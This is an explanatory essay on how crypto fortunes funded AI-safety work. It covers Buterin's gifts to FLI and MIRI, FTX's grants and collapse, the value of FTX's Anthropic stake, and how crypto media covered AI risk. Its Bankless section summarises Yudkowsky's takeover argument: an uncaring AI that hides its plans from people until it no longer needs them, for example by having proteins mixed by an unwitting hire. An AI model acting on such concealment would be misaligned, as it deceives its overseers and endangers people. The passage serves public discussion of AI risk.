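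At least half of the $372.7 million went to sister organisations. FLI gave $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million to set up the Future of Life Foundation, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, which summarises American tax filings. (The Lightcone Foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong.) Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but that can't be right because FLI had only $6.3 million in assets at the end of 2024. The foundations' own filings show that the money arrived in 2022. For that year, Siviq lists $163.3 million in revenue for the Lightcone Foundation, and Cause IQ lists $25 million in contributions for the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora's list doesn't account for the other half of the 2022 grants.

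The Lightcone Foundation now pays for nearly everything FLI does. It gave $45.20 million of the $45.23 million in contributions that FLI received in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*. Everyone else gave about $37,000. For 2024, FLI reported raising only $85,000 from individual and new donors but told the tax authorities that it had received $21.1 million. Kindora lists a $21.05 million grant from the Lightcone Foundation to FLI, which accounts for the difference almost exactly.

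Max Tegmark, FLI's president, also leads the Lightcone Foundation, so FLI is in effect drawing on its own savings. Those savings came almost entirely from Buterin's gift, and some remain. Kindora lists the foundation's assets as $174.4 million, though it's unclear for which year. Buterin has since broken publicly with FLI, but he attached no conditions to the gift.

Some of the money has gone to things other than AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has paid for research into the effects of nuclear war, a project to conserve biodiversity and a charity that tries to improve the news. For AI, FLI's *2025 grants* lists support for an association of researchers working on safe and ethical AI, and for a fellowship that helps people start careers in European AI policy.

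### Did effective altruists persuade Buterin?

In early May 2021, members of private Facebook groups for effective altruists who invested in crypto discussed the billions of dollars in memecoins in Buterin's wallet. Several tried to persuade him to donate, some by writing to him directly and others through people who knew him better. He made the donations less than two days after those discussions. Greg Colbourn, an effective altruist who followed the effort closely, wasn't sure they could claim credit but thought they might well have had some influence.

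Buterin already knew about AI safety when he received the messages, having given MIRI more than $1 million and been active on LessWrong. The timing suggests that the messages had some influence, but more plausibly they affected when he gave, or convinced him that the coins were worth the trouble of the laptop and the new wallet.

His choice of recipients also doesn't look like the work of an AI-safety lobby. He sent 13,292 ether to GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health. At the price MIRI reported for its own ether, that was worth about $55 million, nearly 13 times what MIRI got. The Methuselah Foundation, which works on ageing, received tokens with a quoted value of about $330 million. FLI ended up with much more than he expected, since he thought its coins would raise no more than $25 million.

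The episode led several effective-altruist organisations to prioritise setting up Ethereum wallets that release money only when more than one person approves, so that they could safely accept the next large donation.

### Tallinn, McCaleb and Macroscopic

Only part of Jaan Tallinn's giving is crypto money. He made his first fortune from Skype, invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, and holds a lot of crypto. In 2020 he pledged to fund grants each year worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price. In 2022, when ether briefly fell below $1,000, the minimum was a little under $20 million. The pledge suggests ether was a significant part of his wealth, but it doesn't show what he sold to pay for any particular grant.

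Much of his money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019 and gave away about $35 million in 2025, mostly to reduce existential risk from AI. The fund matters more than its size suggests because it pays for groups that the biggest funder has avoided. In late 2024 Benjamin Todd, who had helped to choose SFF's grants, estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI-safety money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* listed several categories that Good Ventures had stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and rationalist organisations such as LessWrong and MIRI. He guessed that these groups could compete for only about a quarter of the money available. SFF had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in the round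 he helped with. It gave more than $19 million, and Todd thought there were still projects worth funding when the money ran out.

Todd also mentioned the Navigation Fund as a newer source of large grants. Its founder, Jed McCaleb, made his fortune in crypto by co-founding the payment networks Ripple and Stellar.

Macroscopic Ventures is harder to classify because its founders' identities don't establish where its capital came from, and it also invests for profit. The estimates below therefore don't count its funding as crypto money. Ruairi Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded the Swiss non-profit in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It was later renamed Polaris Ventures and then Macroscopic. It gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to give about $100 million in 2026, for work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation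 between advanced AIs.

### Crypto's share, year by year

Nobody keeps a complete record of AI-safety donations, so crypto's share can only be estimated roughly. Other donors probably gave $50 million to $75 million in 2021, so crypto supplied about 90% of AI-safety philanthropy that year if you count gifts when they are received. The share is lower if you count money when it is spent, because FLI spent only $16.1 million that year.

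The estimates from 2021 onwards therefore count money when a charity spends it or a funder grants it to someone else, while the 2017 estimate counts gifts when they arrive. For MIRI, the later estimates use the maximum the anonymous donor allowed it to spend, plus Buterin's ether in 2021. They count all of FLI's spending as AI safety, which overstates the amount, but leave out its 2022 grants because so much of that money went to its sister foundations.

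| Year | Crypto money | All philanthropic money | Crypto's share | Share if all SFF money is crypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1–2 million | $9 million | 11–22% | SFF did not exist |
| 2021 | Up to $23 million | $73–98 million | 23–31% | Unknown |
| 2022 | $41 million | $124 million | 33% | 39% |
| 2025 | $52 million | $606 million | 9% | 14% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $46 million | $1.8 billion | 3% | 4% |

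The totals come from different sources. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. The 2021 range runs from the philosopher Toby Ord's upper estimate for 2020, $50 million, to near the $73 million that Open Philanthropy alone spent in 2022. The 2022 total adds the FTX Future Fund, SFF and a few smaller sources to that $73 million. The 2025 total adds up the main funders, led by Coefficient Giving with about $400 million. The 2026 forecast uses what the funders expect to give and assumes that FLI will spend as much as it did in 2025.

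No comparable totals exist for the years in between. For late 2024, Todd estimates that more than half of the money came from Good Ventures, which would mean that crypto supplied less than half.

Crypto's share of AI-safety funding fell because funding from other sources grew faster. Between 2022 and 2025, crypto funding rose from about $41 million to $52 million, even though FTX had disappeared, while total funding grew almost fivefold.

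The true share could easily be higher than these figures. Someone who sells bitcoin and then donates dollars looks like any other donor, and funders such as Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich people on their giving, combine money from many sources. If all of Macroscopic's and SFF's money came from crypto, the share for 2025 would be 19%. But the estimates also include FLI's grants for nuclear research and biodiversity, and count all the money MIRI was free to spend as if it had spent it, which makes them higher. None of these corrections would make crypto the main source of AI-safety money in 2025.

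### Newer and larger fortunes

MIRI's recent donors show how the field's funding has changed. In early 2026 Moskovitz gave it $10 million, more than twice the value of Buterin's 2021 gift of ether. Good Ventures had stopped funding MIRI by the time Todd wrote. An anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million in January to complete the fundraiser that had fallen short. That gift may be crypto money, since one of the anonymous Ethereum investors on MIRI's list of large donors gave in 2026.

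AI companies are now producing much larger fortunes. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has initially committed $25 billion to two programmes, curing diseases and "AI resilience". It expects to spend around $250 million on AI resilience in 2026, about five times what FLI spent in 2025. Resilience is broader than AI safety and includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

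Anthropic's staff and founders may eventually give a lot too. Fortune reported that the seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They haven't promised all of it to AI safety, and the shares could lose value first.

These donors also have a financial interest in AI, unlike Shiba Inu's buyers. A charity that wants governments to restrict AI companies may find it awkward to rely on people whose wealth depends on those companies' share prices. FLI refuses donations from Big Tech and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, which it can afford to do while the memecoin money lasts.

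## What did the rise and fall of FTX do to AI safety?

Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, FTX, paid or promised about $32 million for AI-safety work in 2022 and went bankrupt that November. Some charities never received the money they were promised, and others had to return money they had already received. Bankman-Fried had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, more than 15 times as much as the grants. Anthropic kept that money, so his largest effect on AI was probably helping to start one of the companies that build it.

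### From earning to give to the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist before he had anything to do with crypto. In 2012, when he was a physics student at MIT, he had lunch with William MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped found the movement. MacAskill told him about "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. If a student who cares about animals turns down a job at an animal charity, the charity will probably find someone almost as good. If she goes into finance and gives the charity $150,000 a year, it can hire two or three more people.

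Sam Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his pay. In 2017 he started his own firm, Alameda Research, which made its first big profits by buying bitcoin in America and selling it in Japan, where the price was higher. Many of its early employees and some of its lenders, including Jaan Tallinn, were effective altruists. In 2019 Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX, which investors eventually valued at $32 billion.

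In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which supported work on AI, pandemics and other things that might affect the long-term future. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran it, and MacAskill was an adviser. The fund hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. To move quickly, it invited anyone to apply and gave more than 100 people their own budgets to award to projects they liked.

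In September 2022 the fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates about AI. One estimate was a 15% chance that, if someone built AGI by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential. FTX collapsed before the fund could award the prizes, and Open Philanthropy later ran a much smaller contest.

### How much did FTX give?

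Published totals range from $132 million to more than $530 million because they count different things. The $132 million figure covers the 262 grants and investments that the Future Fund had made by the end of June 2022, across all its causes.

A figure of about $160 million refers to commitments and appears to be a running total from that September. It would include most or all of the $132 million, so adding the two would count the same grants twice. The fund had paid some of the $160 million by the time FTX failed, although people sometimes describe it as money that grantees never received. There is no reliable public figure for how much remained unpaid.

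The New York Times reported the largest total, more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article published the month after the bankruptcy, repeats that total and lists $500 million for Anthropic and $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. These add up to $530 million, so the total almost certainly includes the Anthropic investment. If so, about 94% of it bought shares, which Bankman-Fried could hope to sell at a profit.

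### The collapse

FTX had its own token, FTT, and supported its price by using part of FTX's profits to buy FTT back. On 2 November 2022 the crypto news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. Alameda was supposed to be separate from FTX, but a large part of its $14.6 billion in assets was FTT. Alameda couldn't have sold that much FTT for anything near its quoted price, for the same reason that Buterin couldn't have sold all his memecoins at theirs.

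Four days later Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its own FTT. The price fell, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, taking out about $5 billion before FTX stopped paying on 8 November. Binance agreed to buy FTX that day but backed out the next, after looking at FTX's accounts.

FTX could not repay all its customers because it had let Alameda use about $8 billion of their deposits. FTX's software normally closed a customer's losing trades before the account fell below zero. Bankman-Fried's team had exempted Alameda from this rule, so Alameda could run up an enormous debt to the other customers without their knowledge. It used the money to repay lenders, make risky trades, invest in start-ups, buy expensive property and fund political donations.

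Beckstead, MacAskill and the three other members of the Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. He lost his appeal in June 2026 and in September asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026). He still says he is innocent and would welcome a pardon, as Li reported in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview* (2026).

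### What the charities lost

A clawback is a bankruptcy estate's demand that someone return money paid out before the collapse. US law lets an estate recover payments from the previous two years, and often longer, if the company was insolvent and got less than fair value in return. This applies even if the recipient did nothing wrong. A shop that sold FTX $50,000 worth of computers can argue that FTX got fair value for its money. A charity that received a $50,000 grant has a much weaker defence, because it gave FTX nothing in exchange.

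The largest repayment came from Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation for the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects. It agreed to pay the estate $26.8 million, everything its British and American charities had received from FTX in 2022. Much of that money was for effective altruism in general, not AI safety.

The estate also pursued two groups closer to AI. In October 2023 it asked the court to help it get records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that had received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022. In 2024 it sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, for almost $5 million. About $1 million of that had gone towards buying a hotel in Berkeley that Lightcone turned into a conference centre.

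The Alignment Research Center, an AI-safety non-profit, decided to return its $1.25 million grant without waiting for a court ruling. It argued that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers, whatever its legal status. This was a good argument, but acting on it was easier for a charity that still had the money than for one that had already spent it on salaries.

People who were still expecting money had nothing to return, but some of them were worse off than those who had been paid. A researcher might have left a job or turned down another grant because the Future Fund had promised her a year's salary. Some organisations had received FTX money but were afraid to spend it because they might have to return it in a clawback. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, but it also paused most new longtermist grants for a while because its own money now had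 to cover a larger share of the field.

The Future Fund had supplied about a quarter of AI-safety philanthropy in 2022, so its collapse was a serious loss to the field. The timing was bad, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy and many more people became interested in AI safety. But by 2025, other donors had more than replaced the money.

The larger loss may have been the grants that Bankman-Fried would have made later, since a fund that gave away $1 billion a year could have changed the whole field. But it is hard to say that the collapse destroyed those grants, because he never had the money for them. FTX looked rich enough to make them partly because nobody outside the company knew that customers' deposits were missing.

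### The Anthropic shares

Mutual acquaintances introduced Bankman-Fried to Dario Amodei soon after Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Both men were concerned about the risks of powerful AI, according to Grigera Naón's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (2026). In October 2021 Bankman-Fried used Alameda to invest $500 million in Anthropic for about 13.5% of the company. This was most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in that funding round. At the time, the company had around 40 employees and hadn't released Claude yet.

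The $500 million came from FTX's customers. Anthropic could keep it because Alameda had received shares in return, which the estate could sell. The estate sold them in two rounds in 2024, for about $884 million and $452 million. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and by the end of that day the same shares were worth about $43.3 billion.

| Date | FTX's share of Anthropic | Price per share, adjusted for the 2026 split | Value of FTX's shares |
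|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021, purchase | 13.56% | $1.12 | $500 million |
| 2024, sale by the estate | 7.84% | $3.00 | $1.34 billion |
| 19 November 2026, if the estate had kept them | About 2.5% | $97.17 | $43.3 billion |

Some sources say FTX had 44.5 million Anthropic shares and others say 445 million, because of a stock split. FTX owned 44,539,240 preferred shares, according to 虎嗅网's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Anthropic then split its Class A and Class N shares ten for one on 17 September 2026, making each new share worth a tenth as much, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), a Chinese news flash.

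If each of FTX's preferred shares had converted into one ordinary share before the split, FTX would have held 445,392,400 shares after it. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so FTX's stake would have been worth $43.28 billion. Multiplying the old number of shares by the new price gives $4.3 billion, which is ten times too low. The result is the same whether FTX would have received Class A or Class N shares. Class A shares carry votes and Class N shares generally don't, but their holders otherwise have the same rights except over conversion, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

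EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gives a much larger figure, $117.6 billion, by multiplying the 7.84% of Anthropic that FTX owned in 2024 by a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion. This calculation does not account for dilution. When a company issues new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it, even if they sell nothing.

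Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $1 million each, and Maria owns ten of them, or 10%. The company sells 100 new shares to other investors at the same price. It is now worth $200 million, including the $100 million the investors paid. Maria's ten shares are still worth $10 million, but they are now 5% of the company. Multiplying her old 10% by the new $200 million gives $20 million, which is twice what her shares are worth.

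Anthropic issued many new shares between 2024 and 2026. It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so $43.3 billion would have been about 2.5% of the company. At EconoTimes' valuation of $1.5 trillion, that stake would have been worth about $37 billion, less than a third of $117.6 billion. EconoTimes acknowledged, though not in its headline, that its calculation ignored dilution after 2024.

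Reports have also exaggerated Jane Street's profit. Grigera Naón writes that Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer, bought all $1.34 billion of the shares, but the first sale alone had 24 buyers. An investment company linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought about $500 million, Jane Street about $100 million and a fund affiliated with Fidelity $45 million. If Jane Street kept its shares, they were worth about $3.2 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading.

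### Should the estate have kept the shares?

In an interview with The New York Times in November 2026, Bankman-Fried criticised the administrators for selling. The month before, he had spoken to The Economist from prison. Hindustan Times republished that interview under the headline *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* (2026).

His complaint has some merit, since the shares would have been worth more than five times the $8 billion shortfall in FTX's accounts. But the estate's job was to repay creditors, many of whom had already waited more than a year for their savings. Keeping over a billion dollars in a single start-up would have been a gamble with their money, and they had never agreed to invest in Anthropic.

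The later value of FTX's Anthropic stake also couldn't have saved FTX in 2022, because customers wanted their money the week it collapsed and nobody could have sold a large stake in a small private company in time. Before the trial, prosecutors asked Judge Kaplan to stop the defence from bringing up Anthropic's growing value. At the sentencing, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins, and said that such a thief doesn't deserve a shorter sentence.

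Whether he has paid his debts depends on whether you measure them in dollars or bitcoin. The estate's plan promised nearly all customers about 118% of their accounts' dollar value on the day of the bankruptcy. It valued a bitcoin at $16,871, so someone who had one bitcoin at FTX would get about $19,900. That was not enough to buy it back on 3 December 2026, when a bitcoin cost about $52,800 even after a crash.

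### Did expected-value reasoning encourage the fraud?

Many critics blamed the collapse on the way effective altruists think about risk, and they had plenty of Bankman-Fried's own remarks to cite. In March 2022, for example, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and keep playing, as long as the extra worlds were really as good as the first.

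Each round multiplies the expected number of worlds by 1.02 (0.51 times two), so after ten rounds it is about 1.22. But there is only about a 0.12% chance (0.51 to the tenth power) of surviving all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 worlds. Otherwise, none are left. Someone who cares only about the expected number should keep playing, even though he will almost certainly destroy everything.

He took a similar view of money. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet on heads, at even odds, with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. If she bets half her money each time, her average wealth grows by 1% a bet. But if she wins ten bets and loses ten, she has less than 6% of her money left, because each win multiplies it by 1.5 and each loss halves it. A few very lucky gamblers raise the average. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, she would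 bet only 2% each time, and ten wins and ten losses would lose her less than half a percent.

Bankman-Fried argued on Twitter that he should bet more than the formula recommends. Most people benefit less from their second million dollars than from their first, so they have reason to be cautious, but a donor's second million can buy nearly as many malaria nets as the first. This argument is reasonable for a small donor but much weaker for someone who provides a quarter of a field's money, because if he goes bankrupt, the organisations that rely on him may have to fire people and abandon projects.

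An argument for taking big risks with your own money doesn't justify stealing, but Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried, connected the two at his trial. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges actions only by their effects on total well-being, and that he didn't think rules like "don't steal" fit into this. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame him, but her description matches what he told interviewers before the collapse.

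There is also evidence against blaming Bankman-Fried's behaviour on expected-value reasoning. A few days after the bankruptcy, he suggested in messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper that much of his talk about ethics had been for show, although he later disputed that reading. His behaviour also doesn't need an unusual explanation, since many people who have never heard of expected value have covered up losses with other people's money. Alameda's lenders wanted their money back in mid-2022, after crypto prices had crashed, and paying them with customers' deposits hid the problem.

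MacAskill responded that effective altruists had always warned against this kind of reasoning. He pointed to passages, including some in his own books, arguing that people shouldn't do serious harm for the sake of a greater good. Even a strict utilitarian could have seen that the fraud was a terrible bet, since it risked the savings of perhaps a million customers and the reputation of every cause Bankman-Fried supported.

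This is true, but it doesn't entirely answer the critics. A person who wants to do something is likely to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the chance of getting caught. A rule against taking customers' money protects them from these errors, but not if his philosophy lets him break the rule whenever he calculates that the benefits are greater. The movement taught the rule, but it also admired Bankman-Fried for his willingness to follow a calculation wherever it led. This is very uncertain, but it seems likely that his philosophy made him more comfortable with risking ruin, and less likely that it was the main reason he took the money.

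### Who was warned?

Some effective altruists had a bad experience with Bankman-Fried before FTX existed. In April 2018 Alameda's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and about half the staff left after arguments about his management, risk-taking and ethics. At one point the firm had lost track of about $4 million in tokens. Charlotte Alter reported in Time in March 2023 that some of those who left had told leaders of the movement, including MacAskill and Beckstead, that he was dishonest and refused to adopt normal business controls.

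Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. That is believable, because the fraud deceived professional investors too, and people who thought FTX was stealing would hardly have kept their own savings there. But Effective Ventures paid for the investigation and published only a summary. More importantly, critics such as Alter's sources mostly thought that even leaders who didn't know about the fraud shouldn't have presented Bankman-Fried as a model for young people or built so many plans around his money if they had heard he was untrustworthy.

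Amodei seems to have been more careful. He later told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off Anthropic's board and sell him non-voting shares. The Future Fund's grantees had less protection because they had no shares to bargain over and no easy way to inspect FTX's accounts.

Months before the collapse, some effective altruists argued online that the movement relied too heavily on crypto, a concern separate from Bankman-Fried's character. They worried that a crash would end good projects, that the money often came from inexperienced investors who would lose it, and that the connection would make the movement look bad. They suggested favouring projects that could shrink quickly if they lost funding.

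They also pointed to an interview in which Bankman-Fried described a popular crypto investment as a box that does nothing but becomes valuable because people keep putting money in it. The columnist Matt Levine said this sounded like being in the Ponzi business, and Bankman-Fried called that a pretty reasonable response.

Most replies to these warnings were relaxed. One person guessed that 40% of the movement's wealth was in crypto, but thought that other donors would keep good projects going, since the movement spent only 2% or 3% of its wealth each year. This turned out to be roughly right for AI safety funding. Nobody who gave these warnings predicted that FTX was stealing from its customers, so acting on the warnings would have limited the damage without exposing the fraud. After the collapse, one commenter apologised for having dismissed the concerns as ordinary hostility to crypto.

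Cowen argued that hardly any of the Future Fund's staff, who worked on predicting threats to humanity, had foreseen the threat to the fund itself, so he was sceptical of their ability to predict existential risks. Their failure is a good reason to doubt their judgement of people, and perhaps their willingness to scrutinise someone who was paying for their work. It is weaker evidence against their claims about AI risk. Sequoia Capital and SoftBank invested in FTX despite having more access to its finances and a strong incentive to judge it correctly. Bankman-Fried was hiding the facts that would have exposed him, whereas anyone can examine the published arguments and experiments on AI risk without trusting the Future Fund's staff.

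## Why do crypto publications cover AI risk?

On 20 February 2023, three months after FTX went bankrupt, the crypto podcast Bankless released a long interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky called "We're All Gonna Die". The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, usually talked about Ethereum and digital finance. Adams introduced Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, as trying to stop AI from killing everyone or, he joked, at least from banning cryptocurrency. The hosts planned to start with ChatGPT, then discuss superintelligence and finish with what AI would mean for crypto.

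Yudkowsky's answers were so bleak that they dropped the part about crypto.

### What Yudkowsky argued

Yudkowsky thought ChatGPT wasn't smart enough to do much damage, but he worried about its successors. He explained superintelligence by comparing it to a market, which suited an audience of investors. Suppose Tom has a theory that Microsoft's shares will rise next week. If the theory were right, professional traders would probably have pushed up the price already. The price may still turn out to be wrong, but Tom can't tell in which direction. A superintelligence would have the same advantage over all of humanity, on every subject, that the market has over Tom. It would also choose better actions than people could. Chess programs already choose better moves than people, so someone who replaces a program's move with his own will usually do worse.

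From there, his argument went roughly like this:

1. Companies will keep building more powerful AI until one system is good enough at AI research to build a better one, which can build a better one still.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about people. A tiny amount of concern would be enough for it to spare us, but he thought a tiny amount was as hard to program as a lot.
3. An AI that doesn't care about people will want the energy and materials they need to live. It would hide its plans until it no longer needed human help. For example, it might order proteins from a laboratory by email and pay someone who didn't know what they were for to mix them.
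4. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one.

Adams asked why good AIs couldn't fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to make a good one, so the first very powerful AI would be bad. Adams also asked why everyone couldn't just agree to be careful. Yudkowsky told him to imagine that piling up laundry detergent produced gold, but that a big enough pile would set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody could calculate how big was too big, he said, and detergent is much harder to control than plutonium. Yudkowsky saw more hope in a technical solution than a political one, though five weeks later he called in Time for an international halt to the largest AI training projects.

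The market comparison explains what a superintelligence would be like, but it isn't evidence that one is coming soon or that it would be hostile. The argument depends more on the claims that AI will improve too quickly for people to react and that nobody will learn to control it by practising on weaker systems. Robin Hanson, for example, doubts that one AI could get so far ahead without its owners or rival AIs noticing. The hosts weren't in a position to press these points, and Adams admitted he didn't know enough about the subject to disagree.

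### How the hosts reacted

In an introduction he recorded afterwards, Adams warned people not to listen "if you're not ready for an existential crisis". He compared himself to a patient who had just learned from his doctor that he was terminally ill. At the end he had to read the usual legal warning that crypto is risky and listeners could lose everything, and Hoffman remarked that crypto was apparently less risky than AI.

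Adams also asked what MIRI had done with the money from crypto donors. Yudkowsky said most of its research hadn't worked out, and that MIRI was saving its last giant crypto donation until it found a helpful way to spend it. He thanked the crypto community anyway and told the hosts it had made a difference.

Bankless normally reserves its post-interview discussions for paying members, but it released this one, *DEBRIEF* (2023), to everybody. The description included the line "The fate of humanity might depend on it." Bankless also sold the interview as a digital collectible, a token that records who owns a piece of art or media, and promised 10% of the proceeds to MIRI.

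Yudkowsky had named several people who disagreed with him, including Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and the hosts later interviewed both. The Hanson episode, *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*, ran for more than an hour and a half and left about two minutes for his thoughts on crypto.

A copy of the YouTube page for Bankless's (2023) interview with Yudkowsky shows 294,537 views. The count leaves out people who listened on podcast apps and includes some viewers more than once. Members of LessWrong published *Full Transcript* because the podcast had got "a lot of traction", and an AI-safety researcher wrote a long rebuttal there. But LessWrong's readers had known about Yudkowsky's views for years, so their interest doesn't show how many crypto investors he persuaded.

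### Two accounts of Buterin's essay

Nine months later Vitalik Buterin published "My techno-optimism", the essay that introduced d/acc. Ten days earlier, OpenAI's board had fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. This gave journalists an obvious reason to write about a famous programmer's opinion of AI.

The crypto news site Unchained ran an enthusiastic column about Buterin's essay. The column contrasted him with crypto's discredited celebrities, especially Bankman-Fried, and treated the essay as an attack on both sides of the fight at OpenAI. According to the column, effective altruists wanted to slow AI down and advocates of e/acc wanted to speed it up, but both would end up giving a few people too much power. The columnist was pleased that Buterin gave "short shrift to the sci-fi fantasies of destructive AI" and thought he was much more worried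 that AI would turn people into passive pets.

The columnist gets Buterin wrong. The essay has a section on existential risk in which he writes that AI "could literally cause human extinction" and that even people on Mars might not be safe. His warning about people becoming pets is no more down-to-earth, because the owners would have to be machines far more intelligent than we are. The columnist seems to have admired Buterin and disliked people who worry about extinction, and so played down the evidence that he was one of them.

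In Fortune, *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023) was equally admiring. Roberts wrote that Buterin wanted more caution about AI than about other technologies, and he called it a "very real possibility" that people would end up as pets to machines. He didn't mention extinction either. He gave more space to Buterin's criticism of OpenAI's board and to Buterin's character, contrasting his empathy with the contempt that Marc Andreessen and the investor Balaji Srinivasan show for their opponents.

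Roberts was Fortune's finance and crypto editor and was writing for its crypto newsletter, so this compares two kinds of crypto journalist, even though Fortune isn't a crypto publication. Both took seriously the danger that AI would turn people into pets, and neither told readers that Buterin had also warned of extinction. The main difference is that the column dismissed fears of destructive AI as science fiction, while Roberts didn't discuss them. The dismissal probably reflects the columnist's own opinions, since Roberts was writing for crypto readers too.

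### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a better test because it had nothing to do with crypto. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. He announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI without enough caution.

Two crypto sites covered an Anthropic researcher's resignation as ordinary AI news. At BeInCrypto, Bashir (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns*, used the words "Kill Us All" in the headline and attributed the fear to the AI companies. She usually reports on crypto subjects such as exchange listings and hacks. Her editors filed the article under technology and marked it as an editor's pick. About ten hours later, Brave New Coin published Ishtiaque's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Researcher Resigns,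 Warns Reckless Superintelligence Race Could Threaten Humanity*, which had a longer but calmer headline. The site tagged it "AI Safety" and "AI Threat", among other labels. Neither article's headline or summary mentioned tokens, wallets or prices.

The general press was at least as dramatic. Kanchwala (2026) also put a deadline in the headline of *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, published in the Free Press Journal, a Mumbai newspaper. According to the more informative summary below the headline, Coxon wanted AI companies to coordinate more and thought safety decisions shouldn't be left to private discussions inside them.

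Nine minutes after BeInCrypto's article, the technology site The Next Web published the most useful addition, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). It reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's agreement makes it harder to discount Coxon's opinion as that of one researcher who has just quit, because Hubinger is a senior colleague who has stayed.

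In a second article, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Kanchwala (2026) added that Coxon had left two months before he would have received his stock options. Coxon apparently gave up money by leaving, which also affects how much to believe him.

The crypto sites published quickly and were no more sensational than other outlets, but their headlines and summaries gave readers less help judging whether Coxon was right. This matters because many people read nothing else. Five articles about one event are a very small sample, and another reporter on another day might have done better.

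### Readers who invest in AI

Many people who follow crypto are looking for the next technology to invest in, and AI is an obvious candidate. Some buy tokens linked to AI projects, and others buy shares in chip makers and AI companies. A warning about AI can matter to them financially even if they don't think AI will kill anyone, because the warning might, for example, lead to new laws or make a company's best researchers leave.

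Bankless has been unusually open about this interest. In May 2025 it launched a separate podcast about AI and other new technologies. Josh Kale, one of the podcast's hosts, wrote in Bankless' *Introducing Limitless* that the team was continuing to "triple down on AI" and mentioned the conversations with Yudkowsky as part of the show's background. According to Bankless' *Limitless Podcast*, the show covers AI safety and alignment along with company earnings, stock analysis and stock-market listings.

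Bankless once told listeners they were probably all going to die from AI, but it now mostly covers AI news. It lists 21 episodes from mid-December 2025 to 11 February 2026. Going by the titles, only one, on testing the morality of AI models in social games, is close to AI safety, and most of the others are about new models, gadgets and companies. Titles are a crude guide, though, since hosts can discuss safety in an episode called "This Week in AI".

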